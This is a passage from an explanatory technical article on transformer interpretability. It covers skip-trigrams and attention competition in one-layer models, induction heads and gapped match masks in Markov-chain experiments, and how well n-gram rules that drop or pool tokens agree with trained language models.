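Each is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK circuit determines where the head attends: its entry for b and a is the score that an earlier token a gets when b is the current token. The OV circuit determines what attention to a token does to the prediction: its entry for c and a is the change in the logit of c if a gets all the attention. With b as the current token, the complete one-layer model is

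logit(c) = D[c, b] + Σ αⱼ OV[c, xⱼ],

where the sum runs over every head and every position j. The first term, D = W_U W_E, bypasses attention and depends only on the current token. It can therefore hold only facts about adjacent pairs, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

An attention head forms the skip-trigram "a … b, then c" when its QK entry for b and a and its OV entry for c and a are both large. For example, if "cabinet" attends to "keys", and this raises the logit of "are", the head has the skip-trigram "keys … cabinet, then are".

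With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, but the head doesn't store them separately. In these models' usual configuration, with 12 heads and 64 numbers per query, one head's four matrices contain about 197,000 parameters, and all the heads share the token vectors. The tables are therefore heavily compressed, which has side effects.

### What the one-layer models learned

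Elhage and colleagues searched the tables for large entries. Some of the skip-trigrams they found are listed here. The first row follows the interpretation in *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies*, a commentary on the paper.

| Earlier token | Current token | Tokens that become likelier | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is, provides | perfect, super, absolute, pure | copies the word or a similar one |
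| Ralph | R | alph | completes a name split into two tokens |
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | writes the Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX |
| Israel | K | nes | begins "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

Most of the heads copied tokens. Attending to a token raised its logit and, to a lesser extent, those of similar tokens, while the QK scores limited the copying to places where the token could plausibly come next. The "Ralph" case arises because the tokenizer has a single token for the name after a space but splits the name in two at the start of a paragraph. The case resembles, in a simpler form, what induction heads do in models with more layers.

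Copying of this kind ignores how the earlier word was used. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* illustrates the risk with "Seeing the dog panting, we all agreed it was a hot", where a head that copies plausible continuations would favour "dog" over "day".

Elhage and colleagues counted the copying heads by looking at the eigenvalues of each head's OV table. A positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of that same mixture. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model copied to a significant degree. The measure isn't conclusive, because some tokens can lower their own logits even when all of a table's eigenvalues are positive, but direct inspection of the tables supported the result.

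### Errors from splitting the pattern in two

A head can't store an arbitrary table of three-token patterns, since it has only one number for each pair (a, b) and one for each pair (a, c). Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function of three variables as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c).

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives the example of a head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". "In" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and "keep" must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay". Suppose "keep" gets 90% of the attention from either word, and full attention would raise each logit by 2. The head then adds 1.8 to both "mind" and "bay", whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The current token can scale both increases together but can't change their ratio.

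Other parts of the model can compensate for these errors. The direct term D can make "bay" less likely after "in", and a second head could handle one of the two phrases. Elhage and colleagues often found such "bugs" and thought the tradeoff probably helped the model overall, though they didn't measure how much the errors worsened its predictions.

Even with these limits, a skip-trigram depends jointly on two separated tokens, because "keep" makes "mind" much more likely only when the current token attends to "keep". A harder question is whether a single layer can also make two *earlier* tokens act jointly.

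### Four strings that skip-trigrams can't predict

If the attention weights are held fixed, the logits are a sum of contributions from individual tokens. Elhage and colleagues relied on this when they wrote that one can "simply read off skip-trigrams" from the tables. They cautioned, among other caveats, that the tables are enormous and that heads can substitute for one another. In a footnote, they add that each attention weight depends on every token's score, because the softmax normalizes across them.

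In February 2023 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris showed how much depends on that footnote. In his counterexample, a model must predict the fourth letter from the first three, and only four strings exist:

ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT.

Each letter is a token. After A, B, C, D or Q, the answer is T in one string and F in another. Any single earlier token therefore leaves T and F at 50% each, but the first two letters together determine the answer.

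No sum of skip-trigrams can solve this. Let a be the amount by which A raises the logit of T relative to that of F, and define b, c and d in the same way for B, C and D. Q is always the current token, so its own effect is a constant, q. The four strings then require:

- a + c + q > 0 (ACQT)
- b + d + q > 0 (BDQT)
- a + d + q < 0 (ADQF)
- b + c + q < 0 (BCQF)

Adding the first two lines gives a + b + c + d + 2q > 0. Adding the last two gives a + b + c + d + 2q < 0, which is a contradiction. Extra skip-trigrams only change the values of the five numbers, so they don't remove the contradiction. If the four strings are equally common, the additive model with the lowest average prediction loss gives T and F a probability of 50% each on every string.

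### How two heads solve it

A one-layer transformer with two heads can predict all four strings, because the attention each token gets depends on the other tokens' scores. The table gives each token's score when Q is the current token, and the letter that token makes more likely if the head attends to it. Shlegeris used scores of ±100,000, but ±10 is enough.

| Token | Score in head 1 | Promotes | Score in head 2 | Promotes |
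|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

For the context ACQ, C has the highest score in head 1 and gets 99.99% of the attention, so the head promotes T. In head 2, A gets nearly all the attention and the head adds nothing. For BCQ, B gets the attention in head 1, which adds nothing, while C gets it in head 2, which promotes F. With D in place of C, both answers correctly flip, to F for ADQ and T for BDQ.

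C has the same score in head 1 in both contexts, but its share of the attention falls from 99.99% to 0.005% when B replaces A. B does not promote any letter and affects the prediction only by taking attention away from C.

One head is not enough for this task. Write w for e raised to a token's score and o for the token's effect on T relative to F. With one head, the model's preference for T is q + (Σwo) / (Σw). Since Σw is always positive, multiplying by it gives Σw(o + q), which has the same sign. This is again a sum with one fixed term per token, so the same contradiction follows. The argument no longer works with two heads because their denominators differ.

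Adding patterns that include pairs of earlier tokens would cover the four strings. But Shlegeris pointed out that, for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer transformer with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute a function that no sum of patterns of that length can match.

### Do trained models use this competition?

Shlegeris built the two heads by hand and expected ordinary training to find a similar solution easily. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* shows trained heads using competition on a related task. Each sequence contains two of the numbers from 1 to 4, and each unordered pair has its own correct answer. The trained two-head model solved the task perfectly.

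Each head ranked the numbers in a strict order and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. The first head's order was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the second's was the reverse. If the sequence contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3, which implies that 2 is absent, so it promotes the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it promotes the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The only answer both heads promote is the one for 3 and 4. The answers a head can usefully promote when it attends to a number therefore depend on which numbers it ranks higher.

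Training can evidently arrive at competition even when a simpler additive rule would work. Under one such rule, each number adds 1 to the answer for every pair that contains it with a different number, and 1.5 to the answer for its own double. With 3 and 4, the correct answer gets 2 and the doubles get 1.5 each. With 3 and 3, the double gets 3 and the answers for other pairs containing 3 get 2.

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reports another small experiment and cites Shlegeris's argument to support it. The model sees two names and then one of them again, as in "John Mary John", and must produce the name that occurred only once. A one-layer model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it was right every time. One head mainly raised the scores of both names, and the other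 mainly raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's.

Skip-trigrams that ignore position can't do this, as Adhikari says, but those that use position can. For example, a rule that adds 2 for a name in either of the first two places and subtracts 1 for a name in the third always ranks the right name first. So Adhikari's result is weaker evidence of competition than the four strings would be. The training data also included all 60 possible sequences, so the perfect score doesn't show how the model handles new ones.

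The evidence on ordinary language is limited. Shlegeris mentioned an informal investigation in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a one-layer language model only moderately well. Nobody has shown how much of the shortfall in these small models comes from competition.

### Can the weights be read on their own?

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, replied that the behaviour is best understood as competition between skip-trigrams. In his view, a QK entry measures how strongly a head tends to apply a skip-trigram, and a stronger tendency can block a weaker one. He compared this to proteins, which have a fixed affinity for one another but can be kept from binding by a protein with a higher affinity. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete but hadn't realised that competition could produce this behaviour. He said the paper hadn't meant to claim that skip-trigrams act independently.

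The two agree that the QK and OV tables, the direct term and the softmax together determine a one-layer model's output for every possible context. They disagree about whether that amounts to understanding the model. For Shlegeris, understanding a weight means knowing what it does without looking up the other weights or the data. The entries for C in head 1 fail this test. Someone reading them alone would infer the pattern "C … Q, then T", but whether that pattern ever has an effect depends on the score of B and on how often B occurs.

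Shlegeris also described how this might happen in a real model, as a possibility that needs checking. A hypothetical head could suggest related nouns in news articles but switch off in computer code by attending strongly to programming keywords that don't promote any token. Someone who read only its noun patterns wouldn't see that they never apply in code.

Olah's main worry, by contrast, is that an explanation based on a particular set of texts may fail on others, and unusual inputs matter most for safety. Olah recalled using only arithmetic expressions to study how language models do arithmetic. Clear patterns emerged, but on the full range of training text the same components did other things, often most of the time. A description of the weights at least covers combinations of tokens absent from the data. But Olah accepted that researchers should also use data, and that calling a skip-trigram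 a "bug" already requires knowing which phrases are real.

Later work at Anthropic suggests that reading weights without data is harder than it seemed, for a reason unrelated to competition. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with a feed-forward layer and expanded its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs. In the direct term, the strongest connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because the model compresses its tables through vectors of only 256 numbers, so unrelated connections have to share parameters.

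The size of a weight was therefore a poor guide to its importance. Turner and colleagues instead estimated each connection's effect on the output over about 537 million tokens of training text. They could remove the 70% of connections with the least effect while raising the loss by only about 0.01 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). This is a concession to Shlegeris's point that the data matter, but the measurements still cover the whole range of training text, as Olah wanted. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied how a model computes its answer to one prompt at a time mainly to avoid such misleading weights.

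Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even a cleaned-up list of connections would not account for the competition for attention. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also found that attention features spread over several heads, and they regard explaining why models attend where they do as the main remaining problem. For example, when a model answers a multiple-choice question by attending to one of the options and copying its letter, the OV circuit explains the copying but not the reasoning that picked the option, which went into the attention scores.

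## How do layers of attention match patterns with gaps?

A head in a one-layer model scores each earlier token by its identity and position. It can't pick out the token that came after an earlier "Mrs", because that token's key contains no information about the token before it. A second layer removes this limit, because heads in the first layer can write information about nearby tokens into each position, and heads in the second layer can use it in their queries and keys.

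### Finding what came next last time

Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it, so the vector at "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came just before. At the second "Mrs", a head in the next layer compares the current token with the preceding token recorded at each earlier position. "Dursley" matches best and gets most of the attention. The head then copies "Dursley", raising its logit for the next token. Elhage and colleagues named this second head an induction head.

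The prediction depends on three tokens: the current "Mrs" and the earlier pair "Mrs Dursley". Any number of tokens can separate the pair from the current "Mrs". Skip-trigrams can also cross such a gap, but each one needs its own large entries in the head's QK and OV circuits. An induction head applies one rule to all tokens, so it can repeat a pair that never occurred in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. To gauge how well each model used extra context, they measured how much better it predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models showed no abrupt rise and formed no induction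 heads.

Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key, one-layer models improved too. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing these heads eliminated almost all the advantage. The evidence for large models was mainly correlational, and other mechanisms that need two layers may have formed at the same time.

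*What Survives the Reset* (2026) directly tests the first step in 127-million-parameter models trained on English. Removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

Matching a single token can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that models became worse at predicting this first "Potter" as their induction heads formed, because they now predicted "Dursley". A head that compared more of the context could distinguish some of these cases, but it would find fewer exact matches.

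### The match mask

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) worked out what an induction head computes when it compares several tokens at once. They used sequences generated by order-k Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. Each sequence had its own randomly chosen rule, so a model had to estimate the rule from the sequence so far and could not learn it in training.

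Predicting from n-gram counts in the sequence itself would often mean relying on a single example or none. With five possible tokens and k = 2, there are already 25 contexts, and a sequence of 32 tokens contains each only about once on average.

A head can get more out of a short sequence by also using partial matches. Let the current context end at position t. For each earlier position s, D'Angelo and colleagues define the match mask as the set of places where the k tokens before s agree with the last k tokens of the context:

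Mₛ = { r from 1 to k : xₛ₋ᵣ = xₜ₊₁₋ᵣ }.

Here r = 1 is the most recent token. Suppose the context ends in "the old red", and "the new red door" occurred earlier. For the candidate "door", "red" matches at r = 1 and "the" matches at r = 3, but "old" and "new" differ at r = 2, so the mask is {1, 3}, which has a gap.

Each place r has a weight βᵣ, and a candidate's attention score is the sum of the weights of the places that match. After the softmax, the probability of a next token m is

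p(m) = Σₛ w(Mₛ)·[xₛ = m] / Σₛ w(Mₛ), where w(M) = exp(Σ βᵣ over all r in M),

and [xₛ = m] is 1 if the token at position s is m and 0 otherwise. Every earlier position contributes to the prediction, and each additional match multiplies its contribution by a constant factor.

A two-layer transformer can compute this exactly. The first layer has k heads, and head h copies the token h places back, so every position holds its own token and the k before it. The second layer has one head, which uses these stored tokens to compare the current token with the token before each candidate, the previous token with the token two places before the candidate, and so on. It then averages the candidate tokens, weighted by attention.

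### An example with two positions

Suppose k = 2 and the sequence so far contains ten candidates. One matches both tokens of the current context, and a follows it. Four match only the older token, and b follows each of them. The other five match neither, and a follows three of them while b follows two. The table compares a head in which each matching token multiplies a candidate's weight by 3 with one in which it multiplies the weight by 10.

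| Tokens that match | Candidates | Next token | Weight of each, at 3 per match | Weight of each, at 10 per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 1 | a | 9 | 100 |
| older only | 4 | b | 3 | 10 |
| neither | 3 | a | 1 | 1 |
| neither | 2 | b | 1 | 1 |
| **Probability of a** | | | **12/26 = 46%** | **103/145 = 71%** |

Exact counting would give *a* a probability of 100% based on one example. With a factor of 10, the head still gives *a* the higher probability, but by a smaller margin. With a factor of 3, the four partial matches together outweigh the one full match, and *b* becomes more likely.

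Regrouping the same sum shows how much the gap contributes. Let γ be the factor per match minus 1, so that γ = 2 for the first head. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the prediction is equal to a mixture of simpler counts, one for each set of places a head could require to match. A set of i places has the coefficient γⁱ, and its count includes every candidate that matches at least in those places:

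- No token required: 10 candidates (4 a, 6 b), with coefficient 1.
- The recent token: 1 candidate (a), with coefficient 2.
- The older token: 5 candidates (1 a, 4 b), with coefficient 2.
- Both tokens: 1 candidate (a), with coefficient 4.

The total for a is 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12, and the total for b is 6 + 8 = 14, as before. The third line is the only one that skips the recent token. Without it, a would have 10 of 16, or 63%, so the skipping pattern alone changes the top prediction from a to b.

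The coefficient 4 for both tokens is also their interaction, since applying the four-measurement formula to the weights gives 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4. When measured in attention scores, the interaction is zero because the contributions of the two matches add.

### The link to classical smoothing

The estimator resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, an n-gram method from 1980 that takes a weighted average of the estimates from suffixes of every length, including the empty suffix. The induction head's mixture differs from this method in two ways.

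A Jelinek–Mercer model uses mixing weights fixed in advance, but the head's weights depend on the sequence. Candidates that match the full context dominate the prediction when there are many of them, and partial matches determine it when there are none, without a separate rule for backing off.

The head also uses every possible set of places, not only suffixes. For k = 5, there are 32 sets, and only six are suffixes. In this respect, the estimator is closer to the 2014 language model that combined skipped n-grams.

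The difference matters most when the full context is new. Suppose the one full match in the example had not occurred. Katz back-off, a standard method from 1987, would drop the older token first, find no match for the recent one, and fall back to the overall frequencies, which give b a probability of 67%. The head with a factor of 10 per match would still use the four matches on the older token and give b a probability of 93%.

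Many models put a special start token at the beginning of every text, and it can provide a second kind of smoothing. In the theoretical construction, its score is a constant κ, whatever the context, and the value the head gets from it is an even mixture of all V tokens in the vocabulary. Attention to it therefore adds e^κ/V to the total for every token, as if each had already followed the context a fraction of a time. If the head otherwise attends only to full matches, this gives

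p(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + αV),

where N is the number of full matches, N(m) is the number of times m followed them, and α is the added pseudo-count. With V = 5, α = 1 and one full match followed by a, the probability of a is 2/6, and each other token gets 1/6.

Large models also attend heavily to start tokens, but perhaps not for this reason. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that about 60% of attention in Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, went to the start token and other "sinks", such as early newlines. According to Oskin, a head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to add. Attending to a sink would then leave the prediction unchanged, whereas a pseudo-count would make the predicted probabilities more even.

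### What trained transformers learned

D'Angelo and colleagues compared this theory with transformers trained on second-order chains over five tokens. Some models had a simplified design that keeps each head's output separate, and others were standard two-layer transformers with feed-forward layers. The researchers measured how far each model's predictions were from the true next-token distribution.

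In one task, every two-token context had its own independent next-token distribution. The best possible method for this task is to add pseudo-counts to the observed counts. Models with a start token came close to this method's performance by attending to full matches and the start token. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches and also came close. Exact counting did much worse on short sequences.

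In this task, a partial match gives no information about the current context. It helps only by moving the estimate away from the extremes, so partial matches should get less weight as full matches accumulate. An approximate formula in the paper implies a factor of about 3 per match after 16 tokens, 8 after 64 and 85 after 1,024.

In a second task, shorter contexts did carry information. The distribution for each two-token context varied randomly around the distribution for its more recent token, which in turn varied around a common average. All the trained models, including the standard transformer, attended to both partial and full matches, even when they had a start token. A hand-built version with only two trainable numbers, β₁ and β₂, did the same and predicted as well as the fully trained models.

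All of them beat every estimator that adds a fixed pseudo-count. Those estimators ignore shorter contexts, so the result does not show an advantage over Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which uses shorter contexts.

The models gave more weight to a match on the recent token than to one on the older token, as the design of the second task would suggest. Two contexts that share only their older token are no more alike, on average, than two that share neither, so ideally a match on the older token alone would get no extra weight. But β₂ must be positive for a full match to get more weight than a match on the recent token alone, and a positive β₂ also adds weight to candidates that match only the older token. This is a side effect of adding separate scores, much like the "keep … in bay" error in a one-layer model.

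These experiments show that trained heads attend to matches with gaps, but they don't show that such matches improve predictions, since neither task had a pattern in which an older token mattered and a more recent one didn't. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) describes work from 2025 that comes closer to this case. That work found that transformers can determine from the context how far back the relevant token is, and it located the circuit that does this.

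### How many layers and heads does it take?

The construction above needs k heads in its first layer. An earlier construction used three layers with one head each. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one head each are enough to count exact matches for Markov chains of any order. A one-layer transformer with one head would have to be exponentially wider, even for first-order chains.

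In the proof, the first head combines the last k tokens into one weighted average. The weights are in the ratio 3 : 9 : 27 and so on, with the largest weight on the most distant token. For k = 3, a token that occurs one and three places back gets a share of (3 + 27)/39 = 30/39. No other combination of places gives that share, so the average preserves both the tokens and their order.

The second layer also needs a summary that includes the current token and leaves out the oldest one. Here the feed-forward layer produces it by extracting the oldest token from the average, subtracting it and adding the current token, whereas other constructions used an extra head. The second head then measures the angle between the current summary and the one stored at each candidate. The two summaries point in exactly the same direction only if all k tokens match. Multiplying the scores by a very large number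 restricts the head's attention to the matching candidates.

The result shows what two layers can represent, but not what they will learn. The accompanying proof about training covers only first-order chains and a simplified model, though in an experiment with third-order chains, a trained model's attention did resemble the construction. The construction also needs more bits per parameter as k grows, so it would not work for long contexts at the 16 bits common in practice.

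Matching a pattern with a gap takes slightly more machinery than matching a suffix. To match only the older of two tokens, a head must compare the token two places before a candidate with the token one place before the current position, so the first layer has to copy from two distances. Matching only the more recent token requires copying from one distance, because the current token is already available at its own position. D'Angelo and colleagues' construction has a copying head for every distance, so it needs nothing extra to handle gaps.

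### Training pauses at shorter patterns

Transformers trained on these tasks usually learn short patterns first. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) trained a two-layer model on sequences of 32 tokens in which each token depended on the previous two. At first, both first-layer heads attended evenly to all earlier positions. Both then shifted to the previous token, and the loss stayed nearly constant for a long time. Finally, one head switched to the token two places back, and the loss fell again.

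Varre and colleagues explain these plateaus through the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to adjust each parameter. Suppose a model uses only the previous token and predicts as well as possible from it. The model makes errors because it ignores the older token, but the errors for different older tokens cancel out on average. Because no part of the network uses the older token, a small change to any parameter has the same effect on the predictions whatever that token is. The effects on the loss therefore cancel too, and the gradient is close to zero. Training slows until random variation or the curvature of the loss moves the model away.

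The proof is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large parameters. It covers suffixes, and an appendix sketches how to extend it to arbitrary subsets, including those with gaps. The extension's construction works only for inputs of one fixed length.

In principle, training could also pause at a pattern that uses only the older token. The older token is as informative as the recent one in this task, but both heads learned to use the recent one first. This is plausibly because matching the older token alone requires copying from two distances, so two parts of the network would have to change together.

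A transformer can predict Markov chains well without an induction head. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated from a fixed set of first-order chains with ten states. When the set was small, the transformer memorised the transition probabilities of every chain and used the context only to identify which chain had generated the sequence. When the set was large, it formed an induction head and could predict chains that were not in the training set. For sets of intermediate size, it formed an induction head first and later switched to memorisation.

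Gibson and colleagues identified four ways the network made predictions, only one of which used the induction circuit. They attribute the upper limit on memorisation to the network's limited ability to encode and retrieve the chains. Language models face the same storage problem on a larger scale.

### From Markov chains to ordinary text

In the synthetic tasks, all tokens are interchangeable, so the only useful check a head can make is whether two tokens are identical. In English, a head can also match words with similar vectors, such as "old" and "new".

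Olsson and colleagues found examples of this in a 13-billion-parameter model. One head copied repeated random tokens, as induction heads do, but also attended to the corresponding word when a sentence was repeated in a second language. Another worked on lists with lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. On a range of similar problems, this head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one, even though they often shared no words with it.

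Pretrained models also contain heads that use more than one token of context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models a sequence containing four orderings of the same eight random tokens, each repeated eight times, with the repetitions shuffled. A token could therefore have a different successor in each ordering. Some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor, while those in earlier layers attended to all of them.

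Removing every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance. In another test, Saanum and colleagues removed a single previous-token head from one model. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it lost almost all ability to choose the right one. The previous-token head had evidently passed on information about more than one earlier token. However, these tests used unbroken runs, so they provide little evidence about gaps.

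A test with English sentences did involve a gap. One prompt mentions visiting San Antonio and seeing the Alamo, then San Francisco and the Golden Gate Bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". At the last word, one of the later induction heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". Six words separate the cue, "Alamo", from the final "San". The preference held on average over 32 prompts, though the researchers measured only attention and did not remove any heads.

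A match mask can't explain this choice. "Alamo" first appears after "Antonio", so the key at "Antonio" could not contain information about it. The model must have connected the two another way, such as through facts learned in training or information stored at the first "Alamo".

The most direct measurements on ordinary prose come from Mistral-7B. Oskin ran the model on passages from four novels and compared the attention to each candidate with the head's average attention at the same distance. Candidates that followed a one-token match got 1.71 times the average, those after a two-token match 3.80 times, and those after a match of three or more tokens 4.6 times. Longer matches attract more attention, as the Markov-chain theory predicts, but the factor per token varies. The second matching token more than doubles the attention, and further ones add only about 20%.

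These figures cover only unbroken matches, and induction made up just over 3% of the attention that didn't go to sinks. Some heads that copied from earlier text didn't choose their source by the longest matching suffix. Oskin looked at cases where such heads predicted the model's next token correctly and a longest-suffix rule did not. In about four out of five of these cases, the words just before the current token didn't match at all.

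In one of Oskin's examples, the heads completed "to pay the" from "to tell the coach" in the scene just before. Oskin attributes such completions to content, such as a shared scene. But "to pay the" and "to tell the" also match in the first and third words and differ in the second, so their mask is {1, 3}, the same gapped pattern as in "the old red" and "the new red". We can't tell which similarity produced the completion without removing heads or changing the words.

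## Do real predictions follow statistics that skip tokens?

Induction heads reuse patterns from the current context. A model can also learn patterns that skip tokens from its training data, which we can look for by comparing its predictions on ordinary text with counts from that data. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) does this using rules that keep some context tokens and ignore others.

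### Keep, drop or marginalise

Each rule treats a context token in one of three ways. It can keep the token, drop it as if it had never been there, or marginalise it, so that any single token may stand in its place. The rule then finds all the training text that matches and predicts the next token t from a ratio of counts:

p(t) = (number of matches followed by t) / (number of matches).

Take Nguyen's example "the tired dog", with "slept" as a possible next word. The counts in this table are invented.

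| What the rule does | Text it looks for | Matches | Followed by "slept" | Probability of "slept" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps all three words | the tired dog | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| drops "the" | tired dog | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| drops "tired" | the dog | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |
| marginalises "tired" | the (any word) dog | 500 | 30 | 6% |

The last rule pools "the tired dog", "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase of this form. "Slept" follows 30 of these 500 phrases, or 6%. Dropping "tired" gives a different result because it counts only cases of "the dog" with nothing in between. Dropping a word resembles deleting a token from a model's input, and pooling resembles averaging over the token's possible values, but here both operations apply to the training text.

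Nguyen chose the three operations to roughly match what attention might do. A head can attend to a token or ignore it, and it may respond the same way to "tired", "brown" and "furry".

### How often the rules agree with the model

Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a 480-million-token collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The test used about 22,000 predictions from 100 stories the model had not seen. For each prediction, Nguyen selected the rule whose next-token distribution was closest to the model's, measured by total variation distance. The rule and the model agree if they have the same top token.

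Nguyen repeated the test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using ten unseen stretches of 2,048 tokens. The table gives the results for rules that use up to seven context tokens.

| Rules available | Number of rules | Agreement, TinyStories | Average distance | Agreement, Wikipedia | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| back-off (longest suffix found in the training data) | 1 | 56.7% | 0.466 | 43.9% | 0.600 |
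| suffixes of any length | 8 | 65.6% | 0.381 | 52.8% | 0.483 |
| suffixes, or tokens dropped anywhere | 128 | 71.1% | 0.335 | 58.3% | 0.440 |
| tokens dropped or marginalised anywhere | 610 | 78.0% | 0.274 | 65.0% | 0.388 |

The highest figures rise to 79% and 68% if the closest rule is chosen using the largest difference in any one token's probability as the measure of distance, instead of total variation. The TinyStories model's top token was the actual next token 69.6% of the time, so a rule can match the model's top token more often than that token matches the text.

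In one example, from a story about a rhinoceros called Roxy, the model had to continue ". Roxy loved to". Its top prediction was "play", although the story continues with "climb". The rule chosen as closest also predicted "play". The tokenizer splits "Roxy" into two tokens, and the rule dropped one and marginalised the other, so it matches a full stop, any single token and then "loved to". This lets it match far more text, including sentences that begin "She loved to". Nguyen reports 279,605 matches in the training data, which can contain few sentences about what Roxy loved to do.

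Model size made little difference to the fit. After one pass through TinyStories, models with 160 million, 420 million and 1.4 billion parameters agreed with their closest rules 77.9%, 77.9% and 78.2% of the time. The larger models still predicted the actual text better.

### Rules fit best where training runs agree

Nguyen also asked which predictions the rules describe well. Predictions from common contexts are a natural candidate, since a model gets more practice on them. Nguyen trained the TinyStories model five times on the same data in different orders and compared the five models' predictions on about 6,000 seven-token contexts, which ranged from very common to occurring only once. The average distance between the five predictions for a context measures how much the prediction depends on chance differences between training runs.

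A context's frequency was a weak predictor of how far the models' predictions were from the counts for the full seven-token context, accounting for 35% of the variation. Disagreement between runs accounted for 52%. When Nguyen instead measured the distance to the best suffix rule for each context, disagreement accounted for 74% of the variation. Where the five models agreed, some suffix rule usually described their predictions well, even if the full context was rare.

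If five models make very different predictions, then necessarily no single rule can be close to all of them. The test also found that when the models agreed with one another, some rule was usually close to their predictions, which didn't have to be true. Nguyen suggests treating predictions that vary between runs as noise and looking for rules that explain the stable ones. Because this test used only suffixes, it supports the idea that models fall back on shorter contexts but provides no evidence about whether they skip tokens.

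### How much of the fit comes from choosing afterwards?

Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. With more rules to choose from, a close match becomes more likely, even if the added rules have nothing to do with how the model works. Some of the rise from 65.6% to 78.0% may therefore be due only to the larger number of rules.

Seven context tokens allow 610 rules. Reordering the dropped and marginalised tokens between two kept tokens gives the same pattern, so only the number of each matters. Nguyen's paper gives the total as 378, which appears to be an error, because the same counting method matches the paper's figures for one to six tokens (2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233) and gives 610 for seven.

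The paper considers an extreme version of the problem, in which each token in the vocabulary has a rule that gives it a probability of 100%. Some rule would then always agree with the model's top token, so the agreement would mean nothing. Nguyen replies that the average distance also falls as the sets of rules grow, which such crude rules would not generally achieve. For example, if a model splits its prediction equally between two tokens, any rule that gives 100% to one token is at least 0.5 away from the prediction.

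This reply excludes the extreme case but not the general problem. Each larger set contains all the rules in the smaller ones, so the distance to the closest rule cannot rise. Adding meaningless rules would lower it too, though perhaps by less.

Some of the chosen rules come close to the extreme case. Nguyen lists the rules chosen for 56 consecutive positions in the story about Roxy, and ten of them have three or fewer matches in the training data. One keeps only "She climbed rocks" from "She climbed trees, rocks," and has a single match. A rule with one match gives 100% probability to whichever token came next in that match, so it fits well whenever the model is almost certain of the same token, whatever the reason.

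Even without gaps, choosing among eight suffixes instead of always using the longest adds 8.9 points of agreement on both TinyStories and Wikipedia. Dropping tokens adds 5.5 points on both, and marginalising adds 6.9 on TinyStories and 6.7 on Wikipedia. Part of the 8.9-point gain is probably real, because the longest suffix often has too few matches for a reliable estimate. Smoothing would address that problem without gaps, but Nguyen left out smoothed n-gram models for simplicity. Rules with gaps may also help partly by finding more matches.

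However, a longer context evidently helps in ways that having more rules to choose from can't explain. On TinyStories, the eight suffix rules that use up to seven tokens agree with the model more often than all 34 rules that use up to four tokens (65.6% against 62.4%). The published figures don't allow a similar comparison for gaps, because at any given length beyond one token, the rule sets with gaps are also larger.

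### Controls that could separate the two

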